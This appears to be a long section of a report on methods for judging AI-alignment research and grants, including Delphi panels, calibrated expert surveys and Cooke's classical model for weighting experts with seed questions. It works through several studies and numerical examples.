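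Another approach is to pay for research after it has succeeded. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in prizes for work on AI systems that accept correction, after giving out $27,000 in July. A prize judge doesn't have to predict whether researchers will finish the work, but still has to decide how much it is worth. Harms said the prizes reflected a single perspective and readers shouldn't take their exact sizes too seriously.

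### How to test a funder's choices

A proper test would have to begin before the funder announces its decisions. Each evaluator would record forecasts for every application they consider seriously, including those the funder later rejects. They could estimate the probability that another team will reproduce the interpretability project's main result in a newer model within two years, and the probability that researchers outside the theoretical agenda's group will use its definition in a proof. Brier scores would then give funders a better reason to trust one evaluator over another.

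The fund would also have to find out what happened to rejected applicants. Simply comparing them with funded applicants would be misleading, because the money alone could have made the funded projects do better. The cleanest solution is to draw lots among applications close to the funding line. The difference between winners and losers in the draw would show what the money achieved, and the fund could allow for this when comparing the other applicants it accepted and rejected.

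A fund that won't use a lottery could look at applicants that it rejected but another funder supported. Lightcone Commons already takes applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so several funders may consider the same project. These applicants would not be typical of those the fund rejected, since another funder thought they were worth supporting, but they would have had money to do the work.

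After two or three years, new assessors would judge the results without knowing the original scores or who received a grant. Otherwise they might look harder for achievements in projects the fund had rated highly. At least two people should assess each project, so that the fund can measure how well they agree. Who received a grant is harder to hide than the scores, because papers usually thank their funders and many alignment researchers know one another. An assistant could remove the acknowledgements, and assessors could say when they recognised a project.

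The Alignment Project's shortlist is just large enough to test roughly whether reviewers' judgement predicts success. If half of the 60 funded projects succeeded and 30 per cent of the other 41 did, the difference would be about twice its standard error. Two assessors spending three hours each on every project would need about 600 hours, which is little time for a £27 million programme. They should also assess a random sample of applicants who failed at the first stage, because comparing only shortlisted projects would make the reviewers' judgement look worse than it is, as happened in the studies of grants that NIH had already funded.

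The Long-Term Future Fund could get a more precise answer. From 2022 to 2023, it accepted 50 per cent of the applications that it did not reject immediately, which implies that it rejected about 330 after a fuller assessment. With about 330 projects in each group, a gap of 7 or 8 percentage points between accepted and rejected projects would be about twice its standard error.

Some applicants would not reply, and those whose projects failed might be the least likely to. Others would object to a public verdict on their work. Sempere kept most individual assessments private because a mistaken one could harm the person concerned. A fund could ask applicants for permission when they apply and publish only totals, calculated with both the best and worst possible results for missing projects.

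The assessors would still be judging the quality and influence of the research, not how much it reduced risk. But a funder that couldn't even predict which projects would produce sound and useful work would have little reason to trust its opinions about risk. It is too late to collect forecasts for the Alignment Project's first 60 grants, but if AISI kept its reviewers' scores, it could still follow the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down and see whether the scores predicted anything.

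## How does a Delphi panel work, and does discussion improve its estimates?

A funder that collects forecasts from its evaluators must decide whether to show them one another's answers before they give a final one. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer worked on this problem in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. They asked seven experts to take the position of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The experts answered a series of questionnaires instead of debating face to face, so that they could consider one another's reasons without being influenced by rank. Dalkey and Helmer published the experiment in 1963 and called the method Delphi, but the estimates were never checked against a real outcome because no such attack took place.

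In a Delphi panel, experts answer questions in rounds. After each round, they see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own. The organisers use a stopping rule to decide when to end the process.

Some organisers fix the number of rounds in advance, and others stop once the panel agrees. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used language models as the experts and combined the two rules, stopping when the standard deviation of the panel's probabilities fell below 10 per cent or after five rounds. A panel that continues until it agrees will often end in agreement, so readers learn little from its agreement. It is safer to stop when the answers stop changing, even if the experts are still far apart.

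The same paper gave more weight to models whose answers varied less from round to round. In a human panel, that rule would give less weight to an expert who learned from the others and corrected a mistake, even though the extra rounds are meant to allow such corrections.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA, the protocol that repliCATS uses, is a Delphi panel in which participants make a private estimate, talk with one another, and then make a second private estimate. Marcoci and colleagues argue that people who talk can correct one another's errors and share facts that only one of them knew. They also warn that groups defer to members with high status or loud voices. IDEA keeps the estimates anonymous and doesn't require anyone to agree, which should limit this danger but can't remove it, since participants who meet in a room know who is arguing for what.

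In IDEA, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it and set too narrow a range. Looking for reasons on both sides first should also bring more evidence to mind. Fraser and colleagues use this order in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* but also cite evidence against it.

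When the answer is a quantity, such as a cost or a number of years, a fourth question asks how confident the expert is that the range contains the true value. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts this four-step format for experts estimating the parameters of AI risk models.

The organisers can then convert everyone's range to the same level of confidence. For example, an expert might guess that an agenda needs 6 researcher-years to produce its first practical test, and be 60 per cent confident that the true figure is between 4 and 10. To get an 80 per cent range, the organisers multiply the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/60. The lower end becomes 6 − 2 × 1.33, or about 3.3, and the upper end becomes 6 + 4 × 1.33, or about 11.3. This assumes that a range widens in proportion to confidence, which is only roughly true.

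### Does talking make the answers better?

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of independent answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that just met and talked, Delphi did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and many of the experiments gave students general-knowledge questions, which are very different from judging a research agenda.

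The repliCATS project is closer to research evaluation. It used IDEA to judge 3,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences in 18 months, and another 900 in a later phase. IDEA groups usually have four to seven members, and those at the project's workshops averaged a little under half an hour per claim. At that rate, with five people per group, 3,000 claims would take about 7,500 person-hours.

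In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle and colleagues tested accuracy by giving five groups of five people the same 25 claims, all of which other researchers had already tried to replicate. The average of all the participants' estimates was on the right side of 50 per cent for 21 of the 25 claims (84 per cent). With so few claims, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 64 to 95 per cent. When a claim that replicated was paired at random with one that didn't, the combined estimate was higher for the one that replicated about 94 per cent of the time.

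In earlier projects, averaging the estimates of people who had never talked to one another classified between 58 and 86 per cent of claims correctly. The repliCATS result is near the top of that range but not above it. The earlier projects covered different claims, so this comparison is weak evidence for or against discussion. Some repliCATS participants may have known the answers, because the replication results were already public, although facilitators asked anyone who was confident of knowing an outcome to stay out of the discussion. On the COVID-19 preprints mentioned earlier, IDEA groups classified only 61 to 69 per cent of claims correctly.

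Comparing each participant's answers before and after discussion is more useful. The average Brier score fell by 0.03 (lower is better), and 20 of the 25 participants improved. Of the 625 estimates, 254 moved closer to the truth, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same.

A fall in individual scores doesn't prove that the group learned anything. For any set of estimates of the same event,

average individual error = error of the average estimate + spread of the estimates

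where the errors are squared and the spread is the variance. Take three people who give a claim probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and let the claim replicate. Their squared errors are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.187. The average estimate is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16, and the spread accounts for the other 0.027. If all three now adopt 0.6 just to be agreeable, the average individual score improves by 0.027, almost as much as in the repliCATS experiment. But the group's combined answer is exactly what it was before.

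The other repliCATS figures suggest that more than this happened. Estimates that improved moved 13 percentage points towards the truth on average, and those that got worse moved 11 points away. Across all 625 estimates, the net shift was about 3 points towards the truth. A group's average moves by the average of its members' movements, so the combined answers must also have improved slightly, on the whole. The experiment cannot show that discussion caused the improvement, because it had no comparison group that simply read the claims a second time.

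Participants who gave a wider variety of reasons were also more accurate, which is an argument for requiring written reasons. However, most participants wrote little, and the median comment on whether a claim would replicate had 22 words.

### Panels that discuss grants

The evidence from grant reviewing is less encouraging. In *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals* (2012), Fogelholm and colleagues randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels and gave both panels the same 65 proposals. Two reviewers on each panel scored each proposal, and the panel then discussed it and settled on a final score. Fogelholm and colleagues measured agreement between the panels with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

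Fogelholm and colleagues found a kappa of 0.23 both for the scores the panels reached after discussion and for the averages of the reviewers' original scores. The 95 per cent intervals were wide (0.08 to 0.39 with discussion, 0 to 0.46 without), so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Still, discussion took up the panels' time and produced no measured improvement in reliability.

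The low figure is not unusual. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists it alongside reliabilities of 0.19 for single reviewers in the sciences and 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences. It also lists a reliability of 0.80 from a study that modelled more of the review process, so the choice of statistical method matters.

Fogelholm and colleagues measured reliability, while the repliCATS test measured accuracy, so the two results do not contradict each other. The grant panels also had to settle on one score, whereas repliCATS participants gave a second private estimate. The difference in the questions may matter even more. Everyone in a repliCATS group was estimating the same event, but a panel that discusses how good a proposal is may spend the time agreeing on a meaning of "good" that another panel would not share. Discussion also barely changed the agreement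 between separate committees at NeurIPS in 2021.

### Six researchers value nine grants

The closest case in AI safety is a small exercise from 2022. Sempere, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to value nine grants. The grants ranged from support for individual students to $1,145,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers were friends or colleagues whose judgement Sempere trusted and who already knew something about the grants.

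The participants had to estimate, in hindsight, how much difference each grant had made relative to the others. A grant to an excellent project might therefore be worth little if the project would have found the money elsewhere.

Participants first made two sets of estimates. In one, they used an app to compare pairs of grants, giving answers such as "A is between 2 and 10 times as valuable as B", and the app turned the comparisons into a single scale. In the other, they compared each grant with a similar reference grant, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. One participant thought such a year reduced existential risk by 0.03 per cent.

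They then looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour, focusing on their disagreements, and made new estimates by dividing roughly 100 points among the nine grants.

Sempere was surprised by how often a person's two estimates for the same grant disagreed. Five participants used both methods on all nine grants, which gives 45 pairs of 90 per cent ranges, and in 19 of those pairs (42 per cent) the two ranges did not overlap. If each range really had a 90 per cent chance of containing the right value, both would contain it, and therefore overlap, at least 80 per cent of the time, so no more than about 20 per cent of the pairs should have failed to overlap. Many of the ranges were far too narrow, or the two methods had led people to answer different questions.

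After the discussion, Sempere found that the participants mostly agreed. For a grant to the University of Oxford for research on the global politics of AI, all six final ranges overlapped, but this is weak evidence of agreement because wide ranges overlap easily. One participant's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Another's started at −16, meaning the grant might have done harm, while a third participant was confident that it was worth at least 48 points out of 100.

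The whole exercise took 20 to 40 hours, including two to three hours for most participants. Sempere estimated that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time people could value every grant in effective altruism this way, assuming 300 to 1,000 grants a year.

#### What went wrong

Sempere lists many problems. The briefing contained Sempere's opinions of the grants, which may have influenced participants' answers. The instructions didn't make clear whether to estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value. Some participants thought a grant might have negative value, which the formula for combining estimates couldn't handle. One person missed the discussion and only read the notes, another used only the app at the start, and some gave 80 per cent ranges or single numbers instead of 90 per cent ranges. The summary of answers before the discussion used means and the one after it used medians,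 so readers can't measure how far the discussion moved anyone.

Sempere was not very worried about the briefing, reasoning that its influence would do no harm if the results were accurate. One commenter found this unconvincing because the person vouching for the accuracy of the opinions had also written them. The commenter would have preferred detailed evaluations of whole agendas or organisations to quick estimates of every grant.

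Another commenter thought participants should have given single numbers, because it was unclear what the ranges meant. An evaluator who thinks a research direction has an 80 per cent chance of being useless could cut its estimated value by 80 per cent, or could give a wide range with most of the probability near zero, so two participants with the same opinion might write down completely different ranges. A reader also noticed that one researcher, whose median for a grant was 35, gave the same grant a final range of 250 to 320 on a scale that was meant to add up to 100.

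The participants were also critical. One called the results "clearly mediocre" and pointed out that most of the group had never had to compare projects like these. Another thought the later agreement came from people using common sense as they moved points between grants, not from the pairwise comparisons.

For important decisions, Sempere recommends estimating each step by which a project could reduce risk. In one example, Sempere gave a 12 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30 per cent chance that it would then be built in Britain and a 90 per cent chance that DeepMind would build it. Sempere estimated that the Oxford researchers' work would then raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 per cent. Sempere put the total reduction in existential risk at 0.081 per cent, but the figures multiply to 0.16 per cent. A second attempt, with ranges in place of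 single numbers, gave 0.52 per cent. These estimates are no more stable than the others, but readers can find the mistake because Sempere wrote out the steps, whereas they could not check a participant's 71 points out of 100 in this way.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Sempere considered convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy. It could mean that the participants had learned the same facts or had given in to social pressure. Even deference could help if the group had correctly identified the member who knew most about each grant, though it can also spread one person's mistake through a panel.

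Sempere also mentions Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that two perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event, even if they have seen different evidence. Lasting disagreement is therefore a sign that something has gone wrong. But people who agree can still be wrong, because if they start with the same false belief, they can reason perfectly and reach the same false conclusion.

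In this case, there were other reasons to expect convergence. Everyone had read the same briefing and belonged to the organiser's circle. They all switched to dividing up 100 points at the end, which alone would make their answers look more alike than two sets of unrestricted comparisons. When one person's answers depend so heavily on the method, it is hard to know what belief the group has converged on.

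Sempere suggested asking a separate group to value the same grants. If a second group that had not seen the briefing reached similar values, that would show that the result didn't depend on one conversation. This would test only reliability, because both groups could still be wrong.

### Delphi panels on AI risk

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI, in areas including health care, manufacturing and general capabilities. No published Delphi study seems to compare alignment agendas. The nearest recent one, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ranks risks rather than research.

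The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 completed. The experts assessed 24 types of risk, but rated the severity only of those they said they knew about. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

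The experts estimated a 21.5 per cent chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm if nothing changed, and a 12 per cent chance with mitigations. For AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, the risk most closely related to alignment, they estimated 9 per cent with mitigations, about 8 points lower than without them.

These numbers are less precise than they look. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so one expert could have been thinking of a pandemic and another of a market crash. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Three rounds of feedback can't fix this unless somebody notices that the experts are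 interpreting the questions differently.

The experts still disagreed sharply at the end about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, especially from risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment. Continuing until they agreed might have hidden this disagreement, which is useful to know about.

Saeri and colleagues present the final ratings without the first-round ones beside them, so readers can't see how much anyone's answers changed, though someone could work this out from the public data. Experts who returned for a later round found their previous answers already filled in. This saved time but made leaving an answer alone the easiest choice, so small changes would not prove that the experts had reconsidered their answers and decided to keep them.

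Changes in agreement between rounds are simple to report, as a study on an unrelated subject shows. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), programming experts ranked eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand. They agreed on the order of 13 of the 28 possible pairs after the first round, 17 after the second and 21 after the third.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work, but they suggested a separate Delphi study on that question. A funder choosing between research agendas needs something similar.

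### A protocol for one agenda

The theoretical agenda from the earlier examples rests on a mathematical definition of an agent that accepts correction. "Is this agenda promising?" would be a poor question for a panel, for the same reason that "how good is this proposal?" is. A better one is:

*What is the probability that, by 31 December 2028, a public paper will use the agenda's definition to build a test for trained language models, and that the test will correctly predict whether a model accepts correction in at least 70 per cent of new cases?*

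The organiser also requires the paper to report at least 100 new cases, with models accepting correction in half of them, so that guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. None of the paper's authors may have published with the agenda's authors before. The organiser names two referees now, who will decide whether any paper qualifies, and a third will settle disagreements. If nobody finds a qualifying paper by the deadline, the answer is no.

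The panel then works as follows:

1. The organiser recruits six experts: two who work in the agenda's school of thought, two alignment researchers from other schools, and two from outside the field. The agenda's authors may answer factual questions but don't give estimates.
2. The experts get the agenda and a briefing that contains only facts and sources. They spend about two hours on it alone, then write down a lowest, highest and best estimate, with at least one reason on each side.
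3. The organiser shows everyone the estimates and reasons under screen names. The experts discuss them in writing for an hour, starting with the largest disagreement.
4. Each expert privately gives a new estimate and explains any change.
5. The organiser reports the mean of the final best estimates, a rule fixed before the panel began, along with every individual answer.

The results might look like this, in per cent:

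| Expert | First range | First best estimate | Final best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–15 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 3–25 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 5–30 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 10–40 | 20 | 20 |
| E | 20–60 | 40 | 25 |
| F | 35–80 | 60 | 26 |

In this invented example, F and A had good reasons to change their estimates. F had been counting papers by the agenda's own authors, which the question excludes, and A hadn't known that an outside group was already collecting suitable test cases. E went down from 40 to 25 and wrote only that the others seemed confident, which isn't a good reason. Without the written explanations, a reader couldn't tell which changes were justified.

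The gap between the highest and lowest best estimates shrinks from 55 points to 16, and the mean falls from 25 to 18. The median stays at 17.5. The discussion will have improved the mean's Brier score from 0.063 to 0.032 if no qualifying paper appears, and worsened it from 0.56 to 0.67 if one does.

An answer of 18 per cent estimates how likely the agenda is to produce a working test, not how valuable the agenda is. A funder might choose an 18 per cent chance of a working test over a 90 per cent chance of something minor. The organiser can also ask the same experts how much the test would reduce risk, but should report those answers separately, because no referee will be able to settle that question in 2028.

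The panel would take about 20 hours of the experts' time for a single question, plus the organiser's time. One question can't show whether the discussion was worth having. Wintle and colleagues used 25 claims because earlier analyses had found Brier scores unstable when people answered fewer than 20 yes-or-no questions. To find out, a funder would need about 25 such questions, preferably spread over many agendas. For a random half of the questions, the experts would skip the discussion and think again on their own before giving their final estimates.

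## What can a calibrated survey say about research agendas?

The Delphi panel described above would spend about 20 hours of experts' time on one question about one agenda. A survey collects far more judgements in the same time because people answer alone, once and quickly. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank a whole field this way for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Fifty-three did between December 2024 and March 2025. Their 546 assessments took roughly 17 hours in total, based on the survey's estimate of ten minutes for a category of about five areas.

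Respondents picked the categories they knew about, then said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

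O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
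| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Source: O'Brien and colleagues.

Practical testing and monitoring consistently ranked high, and the theory of deep learning came last. But a funder would struggle to apply the ranking to a particular project. The interpretability paper from the earlier examples could count as a test for deception (3rd), work on validating interpretability methods (13th) or analysis of a network's internal features and circuits (60th). The theoretical agenda would probably go under decision theory (53rd) or "embedded agency" (59th), the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

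### How firm is the ranking?

The area in first place had only three importance ratings, all of them 5. At least one other person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had given it a 3 for importance, the average would have fallen to 4.5 and the promise score to 4.5 × 4.25, or about 19.1. The area would have dropped to a tie for fourth place.

More raters give only limited help in ranking the areas. Sixteen people rated the search for hidden abilities on both questions, more than for any other area, and they disagreed less than the raters of any other area. If they were a random sample of experts, the 95 per cent interval for its promise score would still run from about 17 to 20, which includes the scores of most of the top 15 areas.

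O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research, the subject of two of the METR reviews described earlier. An area's absence from the ranking is therefore not evidence about its importance. The headline list of 15 is supposed to include the areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 fall short on tractability, and two areas that meet the standard are missing.

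Averages can also hide disagreement. Twelve people rated research on AI systems whose safety can be verified, and their average ratings were mildly favorable, at 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability. But the variances were 2.63 and 2.97, while picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would give a variance of about 2. Some of these experts evidently thought the work was close to hopeless and others thought it was excellent, and a funder would learn more from their reasons than from the average.

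### What does "promise" measure?

Respondents chose which areas to rate, and many of the invitations went to researchers whose first-author papers O'Brien and colleagues had used as examples of work in each area. These researchers understand the work, but they have also built careers on it. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues consider this broad optimism a strong signal for funders, but one would expect the same result if respondents just liked their own fields. The survey can't separate the two explanations because it was anonymous and did not record who worked on what. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a future survey should ask respondents which areas they work in.

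Another difficulty is that multiplying the average importance and tractability ratings does not estimate risk reduced per dollar, because nobody estimated how much of the problem $10 million would solve. Someone who strongly agrees that an area would "significantly reduce" risk is confident that the reduction passes some threshold, but doesn't say how large it is. An area that would certainly cut the risk by a twentieth could get a 5, while one with an even chance of halving it could get a 3. The importance rating also assumes that researchers solve the area's core problems, while the tractability rating requires only measurable progress.

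Even the order depends on the arbitrary choice of how to number the answer scale. Research on how language models reason (5.00 and 3.50) currently ranks two places above research on evaluation methods (4.14 and 4.20), but it would fall below it if the same answers were scored from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5.

Finally, nobody tested the respondents' calibration, and these questions couldn't be used to test it, because no future event would show that a tractability rating of 4 was wrong. But the tractability statement comes close to a forecast, and O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each area. A calibrated survey would turn those indicators into quantities, ask respondents for ranges, and include seed questions to find out whose ranges to trust.

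### Scoring experts with seed questions

Roger Cooke's classical model is the most widely used way of doing this. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes how it works. For each seed question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. For example, an expert asked what percentage of deceptive answers a certain detector will catch might reply 40, 70 and 90.

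The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organiser counts where the true answers to N seed questions actually fell, and calls the resulting proportions s. The distance between the two sets of numbers is

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

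where "ln" is the natural logarithm and an empty interval adds zero. For a well-calibrated expert with many independent seed questions, 2N·I(s, p) follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics. The calibration score is the probability, according to that curve, that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and the true answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times in the four intervals. The truth was outside the expert's 90 per cent range six times, when it should have been outside about once. Then

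I = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) ≈ 0.75

and 2N·I is about 15, which gives a calibration score of about 0.002. Other patterns do much better:

| True answers in each interval | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

The expert in the second row never missed, but scores less than the first because 90 per cent ranges should miss occasionally. The difference means very little. Hanea and Nane advise against using the score for fine distinctions among experts who score above 0.05, partly because the chi-squared curve is a poor approximation with only ten seeds. The score is better at identifying badly overconfident experts, who are common. Of 322 experts in professional studies up to 2006, 73 per cent scored below 0.05.

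An expert could become well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the classical model also has an information score. It measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than a flat one over the whole plausible range. Let r₁ to r₄ be the share of that range taken up by each interval. The score for one question is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

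and the organiser averages it over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Suppose one expert has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55, and another has scores of 0.002 and 1.15. The products are 0.46 and 0.0023, so the first expert gets more than 99 per cent of their combined weight, because the second expert's narrower ranges don't make up for poor calibration. The organiser can also give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff, usually the one that makes the combined answers score best on the seed questions. The final answer to each question of interest is a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

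### Do the weights beat a simple average?

In early comparisons, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that those comparisons judged both methods by Cooke's own formula, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. An expert who was lucky on those questions would get a large weight, and the same lucky answers would then make that weight look justified.

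A fairer test sets the weights using some of the seed questions and scores them on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies conducted after 2006, using 80 per cent of each study's seed questions to set the weights and repeating the test for every possible split. Averaged over the splits, performance weights got a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand.

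The combined score is calibration multiplied by information. On the held-back questions, performance weights had a calibration score about three quarters that of equal weights, but their answers were about twice as informative. Performance weighting therefore gives a funder narrower ranges that are somewhat less trustworthy. That may suit someone choosing between similar projects, but a funder who mainly fears an unpleasant surprise might prefer the wider ranges. The test is also weak evidence about any single study. Many studies had ten seed questions, which left only two for testing, and in four of the 33 studies, equal weights did better at every size of training set.

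Others had used a different test, which removes one seed question at a time, recalculates the weights and checks the combined answer to the missing question. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies this way, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies, then no significant difference in a set of 40. Cooke objects that the test is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of landing heads, another gives it 20 per cent, and the coin lands heads exactly half the time. The two experts deserve equal weight. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses contain an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined probability of heads for the missing toss then rises from 0.5 to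 0.68, although that toss was a tail.

This is a flaw, although the example uses a simpler weighting rule than Cooke's. Colson and Cooke also found that some of the other researchers' software gave different results from the standard program, so some of the disagreement comes from software rather than method.

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, make the more basic criticism that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit because expertise is so hard to measure reliably and validly. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objected that they had ignored a large body of public data on how experts perform. The later cross-validation partly supports Cooke, since weights set on some seed questions did help on others. But the questions that experts were hired to answer rarely get resolved, so almost nobody has checked whether the weights help on those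 too.

Much of the benefit may come from asking experts for ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several ways of producing a single best prediction from a panel. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median was 29 per cent better than averaging their individual medians. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 43 per cent.

The cutoff is also questionable. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 related seed questions and 40 new ones. On the new questions, performance weights without an optimised cutoff had 13 to 19 per cent lower error than equal weights. With an optimised cutoff, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and most of the gain disappeared. A small alignment panel would therefore do better to leave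 the cutoff out. Alternatively, it could keep equal weights and use the seed questions only to warn readers if the panel's combined ranges are too narrow.

### Which seed questions would suit alignment?

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that are on the same subject as the questions of interest and ask about future events. Alignment research provides plenty of these. A panel organiser could ask about unpublished experimental results, replications under way, or results on a model about to be released.

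An unpublished result is the quickest to use because somebody already knows the answer, so the organiser can score the experts on the same day. But in a small field, some of the experts may know it too, because they reviewed the draft or work near its authors, and they would then appear better calibrated than they are. An unfinished replication avoids this problem because nobody knows its result yet, though the organiser would have to wait a few weeks or months for the answer. For the interpretability paper, a good question would be "When a new team repeats the experiment on 500 fresh deceptive answers, in what percentage will the pattern of activity appear?"

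A new model can provide many seeds at once, since an organiser can run twenty existing tests on release day. But the answers may all depend on one fact. If the new model is much more honest than its predecessors, an expert who did not expect this could miss on all twenty questions for that reason alone, and the calibration score would treat them as twenty independent mistakes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* shows that related seeds make the score too low even for well-calibrated experts, and that this lowers the scores of experts with the least specific information most. An organiser should take the seeds from several models, laboratories and kinds of test, which also makes it harder for one company's staff to do well just because they know their own product.

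The classical model works best with quantities that vary smoothly. Suppose experts are asked how often a model will break out of a test environment, and they expect a rate of about 1 per cent. Many will give zero as their 5th percentile, which strictly means a 5 per cent chance of a rate below zero. Hanea and Nane describe the same problem with small counts, such as the number of diseased reefs out of ten. It is easier to ask about behaviour that happens fairly often, or about the number of attempts before the first failure.

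They recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 questions of interest. That is a lot to ask of busy researchers, but the panel can use the same seed questions for every agenda it considers that day.

### Does skill on seed questions carry over to agendas?

A researcher who knows how current models behave may predict next month's test results very well but judge poorly which theory will matter in ten years. Hanea and Nane see no reason to believe that good performance on one type of task transfers to another. They cite two studies in which experts estimated single quantities and how strongly pairs of quantities depended on each other. Experts who were better at one task tended to be worse at the other.

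Some skill at calibration plausibly carries over from seed questions to research agendas. An expert whose 90 per cent ranges miss six times out of ten on familiar experiments is unlikely to become suitably cautious about unfamiliar ones. A very low calibration score is therefore a fair reason to distrust someone's narrow ranges about an agenda. A high score is much weaker evidence that their ranges are right, because the seed questions didn't test their knowledge of anything so distant.

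One way to narrow the gap is to break the agenda into questions that resemble the seeds. For the theoretical agenda, the organiser could ask:

- How many researcher-years will it take to turn the definition into a first working test for language models?
- In what percentage of new cases will that test correctly predict whether a model accepts correction?
- How many papers by people outside the group will use the definition by the end of 2028?

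Performance weights are easier to defend on the second question than on the other two, because both it and the seed questions concern the results of experiments. No seed questions exist for how much a working test would reduce the risk from advanced AI, so the organiser should weight experts' opinions on that equally, even if some experts are better at predicting experiments.

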